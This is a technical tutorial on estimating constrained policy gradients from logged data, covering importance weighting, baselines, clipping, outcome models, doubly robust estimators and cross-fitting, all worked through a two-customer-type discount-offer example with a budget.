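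If a programmer leaves λB in the formula and multiplies the score by r − λ(c − B), then by the same argument the gradient is still right on average, because adding λB is the same as subtracting a baseline of −0.06. But that baseline has the wrong sign here, and it raises the variance from 0.0417 to 0.0474.

#### How the multiplier affects the noise

Let G be one entry of the sampled gradient, and write Gr for reward times score and Gc for cost times score. Then G = Gr − λGc and

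Var(G) = Var(Gr) − 2λ Cov(Gr, Gc) + λ² Var(Gc)

For large λ, the last term dominates, so the noise grows with λ². For small λ, the penalty adds or removes noise depending on the covariance. The table gives the variance for the type 1 logit, with both offer probabilities still at 0.5 and the baseline set to the average penalised reward at each λ.

| λ | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|
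| 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0275 |
| 0.1 | 0.0417 | 0.0264 |
| 0.4 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| 1 | 0.0319 | 0.0306 |
| 2 | 0.1100 | 0.0650 |

The variance falls at first because purchases and costs tend to occur together, so subtracting some of the cost cancels part of the variation in reward. If type 1 customers bought 20 per cent of the time with an offer and 60 per cent without one, reward and cost would be negatively correlated. The variance with a baseline would then rise from the start, reaching 0.0556 at λ = 1 instead of 0.0306.

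#### Choosing the baseline

The average penalised reward is a common baseline but not always a good one. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) proves that the baseline that minimises variance is a weighted average of the penalised reward, weighting each action by its probability times the squared length of its score. Any other baseline adds variance in proportion to its squared distance from this one.

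At p₁ = 0.5 the two scores have the same length, so the weighted average equals the ordinary average. Suppose training has raised p₁ to 0.9, still with λ = 0.1. The score is then 0.1 for an offer and −0.9 for no offer, so the rare decision affects the variance far more. The ordinary average for type 1 is 0.47, while the best baseline is 0.23. Using 0.47 as the baseline gives a variance of 0.0103, slightly worse than the 0.0101 with no baseline, while using 0.23 gives 0.0077.

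This calculation is trivial with two actions, but for a language model it requires the size of the gradient for every sampled response. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a training system for language models, calls this generally impractical. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighting for language models and implements part of it.

A baseline estimated from the data can also depend on the action, which biases the gradient. Suppose a program samples G actions in the same context and subtracts their average reward from each reward. That average includes each action's own reward, so the expected gradient shrinks to (G − 1)/G of its true value. It is half its true length with two samples and 12.5 per cent too short with eight. Tang and Munos avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the other samples only.

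### Separate gradients for reward and cost

Because L is linear in V and C, its gradient splits:

∇L = ∇V − λ∇C

In the example, ∇V is 0.05 for type 1 and 0.025 for type 2, and ∇C is 0.125 for both. If we store the two parts separately, we can compute the gradient at any multiplier without new data. We can also see that the gradient changes sign at λ = 0.05/0.125 = 0.4 for type 1 and at λ = 0.2 for type 2, the same thresholds as before.

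The reward and cost parts of the gradient can have separate estimators, and if both are unbiased, so is their combination. In Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, the reward is survival beyond a chosen time, and some records end before the outcome is known. The reward estimator therefore needs a correction for the missing outcomes, but the cost estimator does not, because the cost is always observed.

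When the cost of each action is known in advance, a program can calculate the cost part of the gradient for each customer by summing over both actions. In the example, this reduces the variance of the cost part for θ₁ from 0.0469 to 0.0156. But without a baseline, it raises the variance of the whole gradient at λ = 0.1 from 0.0417 to 0.0464, because the sampled cost was cancelling some of the noise in the reward. With a baseline of 0.4 on the reward part, the variance of the whole gradient is 0.0264.

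Rescaling the reward and the cost can unintentionally change the multiplier. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, study a method that samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Applying this to r − λc makes the standard deviation depend on λ, so changing the multiplier on one cost also rescales the reward and every other cost. Girgis and colleagues remove that dependence by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them, though they acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. For one reward and one cost, the effective multiplier is λ times the standard deviation of the reward divided by that of the cost. With offers to 90 per cent of type 1 customers, those standard deviations are about 0.50 and 0.30, so in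 a large sample setting λ to 0.1 gives an effective multiplier of about 0.17.

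## Estimating the gradient from logs with importance weights

The gradient is an average over actions that the target policy picks, but the actions in a log came from the logging policy. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting some rows more than others. In the example, the target policy makes offers to half of type 1 customers, while the logging policy made them to a fifth. Each logged offer to a type 1 customer therefore counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and each type 1 customer without an offer counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The two policies treat type 2 customers alike, so those rows have a weight of 1.

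For a log with n rows, the estimator is

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − λcᵢ) ∇ log πθ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

wᵢ = πθ(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π0(aᵢ | xᵢ)

*Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen et al., 2024) derives the same formula by first weighting the rewards to estimate the policy's value, then differentiating that estimate. The results agree because w ∇ log πθ = ∇πθ / π0.

### The proof, condition by condition

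Write m(x, a) for the expected penalised reward r(x, a) − λc(x, a). If nobody used the log to choose θ or λ, both are constants in the expectation, and every row has the same mean:

E[ĝ] = E[w (r − λc) ∇ log πθ(a | x)]

If the logged customers resemble those the policy will serve, each context x appears with frequency p(x). Only actions with a positive propensity can appear, so the expectation becomes

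Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a: π0(a | x) > 0} π0(a | x) w(x, a) E[r − λc | x, a, logged] ∇ log πθ(a | x)

If no unrecorded fact influenced both the action and the outcome, and customers still respond as they did then, the logged average for each action equals m(x, a):

Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a: π0(a | x) > 0} π0(a | x) w(x, a) m(x, a) ∇ log πθ(a | x)

If the recorded propensities are correct, the π0 that gives the frequency of the action cancels the π0 in the weight:

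Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a: π0(a | x) > 0} πθ(a | x) m(x, a) ∇ log πθ(a | x)

Because of overlap, this sum includes every action that the target policy might take, so it equals the sum over all actions, which is ∇L.

The result holds for any n, even a single row. Kubota and colleagues give the corresponding proof for their survival problem. The condition on θ holds only for the first gradient step on a given log.

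A softmax policy, the usual extension of the logit to many actions, gives every action some probability. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that overlap then requires the logging policy to have had some chance of taking every action in every context.

### What happens when a condition fails

The table shows the gradient for the type 1 logit at λ = 0.1, where the true value is 0.0375. The variance is for a single row.

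| Weights | Offer | No offer | Expected gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.0375 | 0.0830 |
| None | 1 | 1 | −0.0150 | 0.0320 |
| From recorded propensities of 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.833 | −0.0021 | 0.0330 |
| Correct, then capped at 2 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.0250 | 0.0562 |

Without weights, the type 1 gradient has the wrong sign. Type 1 customers without an offer are four times as common in the log as those with one, so they make more purchases in total, and each of those purchases pushes the offer probability down. The type 2 gradient is still correct, at 0.0125. Unweighted training would therefore move offers away from the customers who respond best and towards the others.

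With the wrong propensities, the gradient is almost zero. Subtracting a baseline of 0.35 happens to bring it back to 0.034, but a baseline of −0.35 would give −0.039. The baseline shifts the gradient because the average of weight times score is −0.104 here, and the shift can reduce or increase the error. With correct weights that average is zero, so a baseline doesn't change the mean.

An unrecorded variable that affects both offers and purchases can bias the estimate just as much. Suppose half of type 1 customers are keen. Keen customers buy with probability 0.8 after an offer and 0.4 without one, while the rest buy with probability 0.4 after an offer and 0 without one, so the averages for the type are unchanged. A salesperson who can see who is keen makes offers to 35 per cent of the keen customers and 5 per cent of the others, but the firm records only the average propensity of 0.2. As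 a result, 75 per cent of logged offers to type 1 lead to a purchase, and the expected gradient estimate is 0.061. Recording the probability used for each customer, 0.35 or 0.05, would make the estimator unbiased again, even if keenness itself was not logged.

The estimate is also biased if the mix of customers changes after logging. If type 1's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the true gradient falls to 0.015 but the estimate still averages 0.0375. Multiplying each weight by the ratio of the type's new share to its old share corrects this, but no such factor can correct for customers who have begun to respond differently. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies learning when both contexts and rewards vary between domains. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies a shift between domains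 when there is also a hidden cause.

### Variance

The price of correct weights is noise. Let s be one entry of the score, σ²(x, a) the variance of the penalised reward for a given context and action, and g(x) the contribution of context x to the gradient. The variance then splits into three parts, as it does in the formula Kubota and colleagues derive for the value of a policy:

n Var(ĝ) = E[w² s² σ²] + E[Var(w m s | x)] + Var(g(x))

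The first part of the variance comes from random outcomes, the second from which actions the logging policy took, and the third from which customers arrived. In the example, they are 0.0438, 0.0378 and 0.0014, for a total of 0.0830. This is about twice the variance for data collected with the current policy, which is 0.0417. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient therefore takes about 5,900 rows instead of 3,000.

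Rare actions can make this far worse. If the logging policy had made offers to 2 per cent of type 1 customers instead of 20, each logged offer would have a weight of 25. The variance would be 0.77, and the same precision would take about 55,000 rows.

With continuous actions, the variance can be infinite even when overlap holds. If both policies draw their actions from normal distributions, this happens when the target policy's variance is at least twice the logging policy's, according to a formula in *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026). Penalising the target policy for moving away from the logging policy can limit the problem without changing how the weights are calculated. Levine and colleagues describe several such penalties. They matter most when decisions come in sequence, because the weights of successive steps multiply.

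A baseline also helps here. For type 1, the best baseline is 0.44, which cuts the variance from 0.0830 to 0.0452. Gupta and colleagues derive the single constant baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. In their simulated recommendation tasks, it lowered the variance and sped up training considerably.

### Estimated propensities

Many firms never recorded propensities and have to estimate them from the log. In the example, the estimate is the share of each type that got an offer. Using estimated propensities can give a lower variance than using the true ones. If type 1 customers had a 20 per cent chance of an offer but 23 per cent of those in the log happened to get one, a weight based on 0.23 corrects for the difference, unlike one based on the true 0.20. In large samples, estimation removes the second part of the variance, leaving 0.0452, the same as with the best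 baseline.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) proves that propensities fitted by maximum likelihood give lower variance in large samples if the fitted model can represent the true logging policy. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) shows that in sequential problems, a model that also uses earlier states and actions improves accuracy further in large samples but can add bias in small ones.

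An analyst who ignores customer type would estimate a propensity of 0.35 for everyone, and the expected gradient would be 0.0049, about an eighth of the true value. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the bias by the relative error of the propensities, so small propensities need the most care. Estimating 0.01 when the true propensity is 0.02 doubles a weight, while estimating 0.49 instead of 0.50 changes it by 2 per cent. Propensities taken from a known randomisation rule avoid this risk, so they are worth recording even if the analyst later uses estimated ones.

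### Self-normalised weights

With correct propensities and full overlap, the weights average one across repeated logs, but in any single log they may average 0.9 or 1.2. Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n, which keeps estimates within the range of the data. Suppose a log of ten rows includes four offers to type 1, each with a weight of 5, and the target policy always makes such offers. Ordinary weighting then estimates a cost of at least two offers per customer, which is impossible, whereas a self-normalised estimate cannot exceed one.

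The drawback is bias in small samples. With one row, the weight cancels and the expected gradient is −0.015, the same as with no weights. With 100 rows, the bias is about −0.0009, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the estimator is consistent.

Gupta and colleagues describe a version that differentiates the self-normalised value. The resulting gradient estimate depends only on differences in reward between rows, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. This is equivalent to using the policy's estimated value as a baseline. In the example, it cuts the variance to about 0.046, whereas dividing the gradient by the total weight cuts it only to 0.076.

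The self-normalised value is awkward to train on small batches because it does not split into a sum over rows. Gupta and colleagues describe an established way round this, which is to use ordinary weights and subtract a tuned constant from every reward. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator that combines the bounded range of self-normalised weights with the row-by-row sum of ordinary ones. The estimator is consistent, and in the paper's tests it outperformed self-normalisation, particularly when the model of the logging policy was wrong.

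### Clipping and smoothing

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. In the example, a limit of 2 lowers the expected gradient from its correct value of 0.0375 to 0.025, but it also cuts the variance by a third. The clipped estimate has the lower mean squared error only with fewer than about 170 rows. Bias accumulates over training steps, so the case for unclipped weights is stronger when there are many steps.

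The bias also changes where training ends. At λ = 0.2, the best multiplier for the budget, the true gradient keeps raising the offer rate for type 1 towards 100 per cent, but the clipped gradient reaches zero at 80 per cent and training stops there.

Clipping the weights inside the value estimate and letting software differentiate it is even worse. A clipped weight is a constant, so its derivative is zero, and every offer to type 1 contributes nothing to the gradient. The remaining gradient is −0.025, which lowers the offer probability until it reaches 0.4, where the weight is no longer above the limit.

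Some methods change the propensities instead. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2025) derives the policies that such methods favour with unlimited data. Raising every propensity below τ to τ favours the action with the highest reward times π0/max(π0, τ), so actions that were rare in the log are undervalued. Exponential smoothing divides by π0 to a power α between 0 and 1, which favours the action with the highest reward times π0 to the power 1 − α. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) develops smoothing as deliberate pessimism about actions with little data and gives guarantees on the learned policy.

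With a budget, this pessimism can change who gets priority. In the example, if α = 0.5 is applied to the penalised reward, an offer to type 1 is worthwhile when (0.6 − λ)√0.2 exceeds 0.2√0.8. This happens when λ is below 0.2, whereas the correct threshold is 0.4. Type 2's threshold is also 0.2, so the smoothed objective no longer ranks type 1 first.

### Actions the logging policy never tried

Suppose the firm had never made an offer to a type 1 customer. Every type 1 row would have a propensity of 1 and a weight of 0.5, and the expected gradient estimate would be −0.025. This is lower than the true gradient by 0.0625, exactly the amount that offers contribute. Sachdeva and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the value of a policy, where the estimate falls short by the expected reward on untried actions.

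Ordinary weighting in effect gives untried actions a reward of zero, so the result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the firm codes a purchase as 0 and no purchase as −1, the true gradient stays at 0.0375, but the estimate now averages +0.1 and pushes the policy strongly towards an untried action. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the policies learned with ordinary weights became much worse.

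Experiments on image-classification and credit-card data compared several remedies. Forbidding untried actions removes the bias, but it also rules out some of the best actions, and it performed poorly. Other remedies fill in the missing rewards with either the lowest possible reward or a regression model's prediction. Predictions worked better as long as the model was good, but accuracy fell substantially when some of the model's inputs were withheld.

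They recommend limiting the total probability that a policy may place on untried actions. With a limit of 0.1 in the example, the policy could make offers to at most 20 per cent of type 1 customers. Applying the limit doesn't require a list of untried actions, because the expected average weight plus the probability on untried actions equals one. If the average weight is 0.9, the target policy would choose untried actions about a tenth of the time. The method performed well on both datasets and does not depend on a regression model.

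### Deterministic policies with continuous actions

If the action is a number, such as the size of a discount, a deterministic policy recommends one exact value for each customer. The chance that a logging policy with a continuous range of discounts chose exactly that value is zero, so the importance weight does not exist. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies*, use kernel smoothing, which gives positive weight to logged actions close to the recommended one. With τ(x) for the recommended action, the basic value estimate is

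(1/n) Σᵢ K((aᵢ − τ(xᵢ))/h) rᵢ / (h π0(aᵢ | xᵢ))

Here K is a bump-shaped function centred on zero, h sets its width, and π0 is now a probability density.

Suppose the logging policy drew discounts uniformly between 0 and 100 per cent and the target policy recommends 30 per cent. With a flat kernel and bandwidth h = 0.1, the estimate uses only the rows with discounts between 20 and 40 per cent, a fifth of the total. Halving h cuts the bias to about a quarter but halves the number of usable rows. In general, the bias is proportional to h² and the variance to 1/(nh), where n is the number of logged rows.

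Estimating the gradient requires differentiating the kernel, so the kernel must be smooth, and differentiating it adds further noise. Kallus and Uehara's estimators also use an outcome model. With the best choice of h, their mean squared error shrinks as n^(−4/5) for the value and n^(−4/7) for the gradient, both slower than the usual 1/n. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 18 times as much data for the value and 56 times as much for the gradient, compared with 10 times at the usual rate. Training a policy that randomises over a range of discounts avoids the problem.

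### Known costs need no weights

When the firm knows what every action costs, the program can again sum over the target policy's own actions, using only the contexts in the log:

∇Ĉ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ c(xᵢ, a) ∇πθ(a | xᵢ)

In the example, the inner sum for θ₁ is 0.25 for every type 1 row, whether or not that customer got an offer. The cost part still has a variance of 0.016 per row, compared with 0.141 when using weights.

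The exact calculation also doesn't require propensities or overlap. With the recorded propensities of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted cost gradient for type 1 would average 0.0625, half its true value. If the log contained no offers to type 1, the weighted gradient would be zero, and those offers would appear to cost nothing.

Clipping is especially dangerous for the budget because it can make a policy's cost look too low. The best policy in the example makes offers to all of type 1 and a fifth of type 2, which costs 0.6, the entire budget. With weights capped at 2, its estimated cost is 0.3, so a firm relying on that estimate would believe it had spent only half its budget.

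Without a baseline, computing the cost part exactly raises the variance of the whole gradient, as it does with data from the current policy. At λ = 0.1, the variance rises from 0.0830 to 0.0980. With the best baseline for each version, both have a variance of 0.0452. Exact costs do not correct errors that wrong importance weights cause in the reward part. With propensities of 0.4 and 0.6, the errors in the two parts partly offset each other, so correcting only the cost part moves the expected gradient from −0.0021 to −0.0083.

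Kubota and colleagues apply importance weights to the known cost in their simpler estimator and compute it exactly in the estimator that uses an outcome model. Costs that become known only after the decision still have to be estimated with weights or a model.

### Checking the weights

An average weight far from one suggests a problem with the logged data. In the example the weights have a standard deviation of 0.53, so with 1,000 rows their average should usually fall between 0.97 and 1.03. If the firm had never made offers to type 1, the average would be about 0.75. The recorded propensities of 0.4 and 0.6 give an average of 0.958, which is more than ten standard errors below one when the standard error is calculated from those weights. The analyst should compute the average before any self-normalisation, because self-normalising the weights makes their average exactly one.

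The check should also be run on each group of customers separately. For the analyst who estimated a propensity of 0.35 for everyone, the expected average weight is exactly one overall, but 0.90 for type 1 and 1.10 for type 2. Even group averages can miss an error. If the target policy made offers to 40 per cent of type 1 customers, the incorrect propensities of 0.4 and 0.6 would give every type 1 row a weight of one. The average of weight times score should be zero, and checking it would expose that error. Neither average would reveal that the salesperson favoured keen customers, because the recorded propensities are correct on average for each type.

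The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted rows that would give the same precision. For 1,000 rows, it is about 780 at the start of training. It falls to about 314 by the time the policy reaches the best solution, because the only useful type 1 rows are then the 100 or so with an offer. In large samples, the effective sample size is n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far apart the two policies are. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that this divergence generally has no upper limit.

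A high effective sample size can be misleading on its own. Suppose the target policy takes some action half the time and the logging policy takes it, on average, once in 1,000 decisions. In 37 per cent of logs with 1,000 rows, that action never appears. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, but the average weight is 0.5. If the action appears once, its weight is 500, the average weight is one and the effective sample size is 4.

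### When there are very many actions

Training can still produce a poor policy when the weights are correct and the variance is low. Aouali and Sakhi prove that gradient ascent on weighted value estimates can stall for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and that the number of poor local maxima can grow exponentially. In tests on recommendation data with 60,000, 200,000 and one million items, small changes to the batch size or learning rate could make training collapse. Training was much more stable when the policy could choose only among actions that the logging policy might have taken.

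They got the best policies by maximizing a weighted sum of the logged actions' log-probabilities, with positive weights such as the reward divided by the propensity. For a softmax policy with linear scores, this objective is concave, so it has no poor local maxima. It is not designed to estimate a policy's value and was by far the worst estimator of it, but it produced better policies than every value-based method on all three datasets.

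It is not a ready replacement under a budget, because the proof of concavity needs positive weights and r − λc is negative for every offer that does not lead to a purchase. The learned policy is also random for reasons unrelated to the budget. With rewards divided by propensities and λ = 0, it would make offers to 75 per cent of type 1 and 62.5 per cent of type 2, at a cost of 0.69. Aouali and Sakhi suggest always taking the action with the highest learned probability, which in the example would mean making offers to everyone, at a cost of 1.

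## Adding an outcome model: direct and doubly robust gradients

An outcome model predicts the reward and cost of every action in every context, including actions the logging policy did not take. A firm might fit one by regressing purchases on customer type and offer. We write m(x, a), as before, for the expected penalised reward and m̂(x, a) for the model's prediction of it.

### The direct method

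The direct method puts the predictions into the gradient formula in place of the true values:

ĝ_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ m̂(xᵢ, a) ∇πθ(a | xᵢ)

The direct method takes only the contexts from the log. It uses no importance weights, so a rare action cannot dominate the estimate, but nothing corrects the outcome model if it is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the direct method's failures to model bias and those of importance weighting to variance.

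Let Δ(x, a) = m̂(x, a) − m(x, a) be the model's error. For a model chosen before anyone saw the log, the bias is exactly

E[ĝ_DM] − ∇L = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ Δ(x, a) ∇πθ(a | x)

This is zero if the model is right. It is also zero if the model's error is the same for every action in a context, because the terms ∇πθ(a | x) sum to zero over the actions. Suppose the model predicts that type 1 customers buy with probability 0.7 after an offer and 0.3 without one, but the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. At λ = 0.1 the type 1 gradient is still 0.0375, although the estimated value of the policy is 0.05 too high.

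Now suppose that the predictions are 0.5 and 0.3. Each is again wrong by 0.1, but in opposite directions, so the predicted benefit of an offer is 0.2 instead of 0.4. The penalised predictions are 0.4 and 0.3, and the gradient is

0.5 × 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.0125

That is a third of the true value. Training on this model could also pick the wrong customers, because offers to the two types now seem equally worthwhile. A policy that covers all of type 2 and a fifth of type 1 has the same predicted reward as the best policy, 0.42, but its true reward is 0.39, compared with 0.47 for the best policy.

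Errors that differ between actions are likely when a firm fits a separate model for each action. The logging policy gave the actions to different mixes of customers, so two models that are too simple in the same way can be wrong by different amounts. Lin and colleagues prove that this can bias the estimated benefit even with unlimited data. Their algorithm learns the benefit of each promotion over no promotion, and during live operation an error in the shared baseline doesn't bias that estimate. In a simulation built on real data from a job marketplace, the algorithm fell short of the best policy by 498 units of reward, compared with 620 for the strongest competitor that modelled rewards directly.

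### The doubly robust gradient

The log contains evidence about the model's errors, since each row shows the outcome of one action. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's estimate and adds an importance-weighted average of the observed errors. Statisticians developed the idea for incomplete data, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to contextual bandits. For the penalised reward, the value estimate is

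(1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ πθ(a | xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − λcᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The parameters θ appear in πθ and in the numerator of each weight. Differentiating both gives

ĝ_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ m̂(xᵢ, a) ∇πθ(a | xᵢ) + wᵢ (rᵢ − λcᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ∇ log πθ(aᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Huang and Jiang point out that the derivative of an unbiased value estimate is an unbiased gradient estimate, because one can exchange differentiation and expectation. They use this to derive a doubly robust gradient for sequential decisions. In *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients*, Kallus and Uehara (2020) give the one-decision formula as a special case and say they knew of nobody using it. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, present it as one of the two usual choices, alongside plain importance weighting.

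The estimator reduces to plain weighting when the model predicts zero everywhere. If the model instead predicts the same value for every action in a context, the first term vanishes and the prediction acts as a baseline.

#### Why one correct ingredient is enough

Let π̂0 be the propensity that the analyst uses and ρ = π0/π̂0 the ratio of the true propensity to it. In context x, the logging policy takes action a with probability π0(a | x), and the average error observed for that action is m − m̂. The expected contribution of a row is therefore

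Σₐ m̂ ∇πθ + Σₐ π0 (πθ/π̂0) (m − m̂) ∇ log πθ

= Σₐ [m̂ + ρ(m − m̂)] ∇πθ

= Σₐ [m + (1 − ρ)Δ] ∇πθ

Averaging over contexts gives the bias:

E[ĝ_DR] − ∇L = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ (1 − ρ(x, a)) Δ(x, a) ∇πθ(a | x)

The bias is zero if the propensities are right (ρ = 1), for any fixed model, or if the model is right (Δ = 0), for any propensities. Otherwise it depends on the product of the two errors. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, prove the same result for the value of a policy, without the score. They also note that the bias is zero if, for each context and action, at least one of the propensity and the model is right.

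The table applies the formulas to the type 1 gradient at λ = 0.1. The right predictions are 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones are 0.5 and 0.3. The wrong propensities are 0.4 and 0.6, as before. Each variance is for a single row, with the model held fixed.

| Method | Predictions | Propensities | Expected gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Right | Not used | 0.0375 | 0.0014 |
| Direct | Wrong | Not used | 0.0125 | 0.0002 |
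| Weights only | Not used | Right | 0.0375 | 0.0830 |
| Weights only | Not used | Wrong | −0.0021 | 0.0330 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | 0.0375 | 0.0459 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 0.0375 | 0.0219 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 0.0354 | 0.0218 |

When the outcome model and the propensities are both wrong, the model contributes 0.0125 and the correction adds 0.0229. The remaining bias is −0.0021, compared with −0.025 for the direct method and −0.0396 for weighting. This bias has little effect on training, which proceeds as if an offer raised type 1 purchases by 0.383 instead of 0.4, so type 1 still ranks well ahead of type 2.

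#### When the correction does not help

A product of two errors is small only if both errors are fairly small. If an action had a propensity of 0.02 but the analyst used 0.005, then ρ = 4. The correction then triples the model's error on that action and reverses its sign, so the direct method would have done better.

Wrong propensities can also bias the doubly robust gradient when the outcome model's errors would cancel in the direct method. With predictions of 0.7 and 0.3, the direct method gives the correct gradient, 0.0375. With the same predictions and propensities of 0.4 and 0.6, the doubly robust gradient is 0.0479, because the model's constant error no longer averages out under the resulting weights.

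Adding an outcome model does not protect against an unrecorded cause either. When the salesperson favours keen customers, 75 per cent of logged offers to type 1 lead to a purchase, as do 16.25 per cent of the visits without an offer. A model fitted to that log learns those two rates. Its observed errors then average zero, so the correction changes nothing, and the gradient is 0.061, the same as with weights alone.

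Without overlap, the estimator relies on the model for the untried actions. If the firm had never made an offer to type 1, predictions of 0.5 and 0.3 would give a doubly robust gradient of 0.025. The logged data correct the prediction for customers without an offer, but the error on offers remains. This gradient is still much better than the −0.025 from weights alone, provided that the model predicts reasonably well for offers that were never made.

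Capping the weights biases the gradient much as wrong propensities do, and an outcome model reduces that bias. With a cap of 2, the expected gradient is 0.035 using the wrong predictions and 0.025 without a model.

### What the model does to the variance

With correct propensities, even the wrong predictions cut the variance from 0.0830 to 0.0459, because the weights multiply the difference between the outcome and the prediction, which is usually smaller than the outcome. The right predictions reduce the variance to 0.0452 by removing the part that came from the logging policy's choice of action, but randomness in the outcomes still adds variance however good the model is.

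The best baseline also gave 0.0452, as did estimated propensities in large samples. The three methods agree because they all reach a lower bound that Kallus and Uehara derive for the large-sample error of any well-behaved gradient estimator that doesn't assume a particular form for the data. In this example the bound is 0.0452 per row. With more than two actions, a baseline generally cannot reach the bound, because a single number per context cannot match several different expected outcomes.

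The direct method has far less variance still. With the wrong predictions, its mean squared error is lower than the doubly robust gradient's for logs of up to about 73 rows. For larger logs, its bias outweighs its lower variance.

Dudík and colleagues compared the three approaches on nine public classification datasets. They hid the correct labels, let a simulated logging policy guess uniformly at random, and revealed only whether each guess was right. They then estimated a classifier's error rate from these records, and repeated this 500 times. The direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted poorly. The weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, and the doubly robust ones were more accurate. This advantage grew when they trained new classifiers on the estimates, and it held for two quite different learning algorithms.

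A model can also use signals that arrive before the final outcome. On a shopping site, clicks are immediate, but purchases may take weeks to appear in the data. Takehi and colleagues predict purchases with two models, one using the context and action and the other also using clicks. The first correction uses every row, and the second uses only rows with a known purchase outcome. The gradient stays unbiased under the same conditions, and its variance falls if clicks help predict purchases.

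### Fitting the model on the same log

The proof treats the model as fixed, which is accurate for a model fitted on last year's log and used on this year's. If an analyst fits the model on the same rows used to correct it, each row pulls the prediction towards its own outcome, so the observed errors are too small. *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (2023) calls this own-observation bias.

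As an extreme case, suppose a very flexible model memorises the log. For each logged customer, it predicts exactly what happened after the action taken. For the other action, it predicts the average purchase rate of the customer's type, which is 0.28 for type 1. Every observed error is then zero, so the correction is zero too. The expected gradient for type 1 is about 0.0035, less than a tenth of the true value, even though the propensities are correct. More rows would not help, because the model would memorise those too. On a fresh log, the doubly robust gradient with the same model would average the true value, 0.0375.

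Very simple models cause little trouble. If the model is the average purchase rate for each combination of type and action, the errors within each group sum to zero, so the correction is again zero. But the direct method with those averages is already unbiased, except when the log has no data for one of the groups.

Practical models lie between these extremes. When Dudík and colleagues trained classifiers, they fitted their outcome model on the same training data. They acknowledged that this slightly broke their assumptions but expected the dependence to be weak, which is plausible for a linear model with few inputs but less safe to assume with many. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) studies neural networks when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of rows. It shows that a doubly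 robust value estimate computed on the model's own training data can be inconsistent after a single step of gradient descent.

#### Cross-fitting

The standard remedy is cross-fitting. With five folds, the analyst

1. splits the log at random into five equal parts;
2. fits a model on four of them;
3. uses that model to compute the doubly robust terms for the rows in the fifth;
4. repeats this until every part has been left out once, then averages all the terms.

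The model that predicts a row's outcome is fitted only on the other four parts of the log. Given those parts, the model is fixed, so with known propensities each term is unbiased, and so is their average. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) notes that without such a split, unbiasedness is not guaranteed. Fitting on one half of the log and evaluating on the other removes the same bias, but cross-fitting uses all the data for the final estimate, as *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020) explains. If the logging policy was learning over time, the analyst can instead predict each outcome with a model fitted only on earlier rows, as in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021).

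Each cross-fitted model sees only part of the data, which matters when data are scarce. Jain and colleagues instead train on all the data, estimate how much each row has influenced its own prediction, and remove that influence. Their guarantee requires normally distributed contexts and a known logging policy that ignores context, so cross-fitting is the safer choice for most logs.

When the analyst also has to estimate the propensities, cross-fitting should cover both the propensity model and the outcome model. The gradient estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased, but it can still be consistent. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves consistency for its own estimator if either model has the correct form. For confidence intervals, Lin and colleagues also assume that the product of the two models' typical errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 10,000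 rows, 1/√n is 0.01, so typical errors of 0.1 in each model would leave a bias about as large as the sampling noise. This condition holds automatically when the propensities are recorded.

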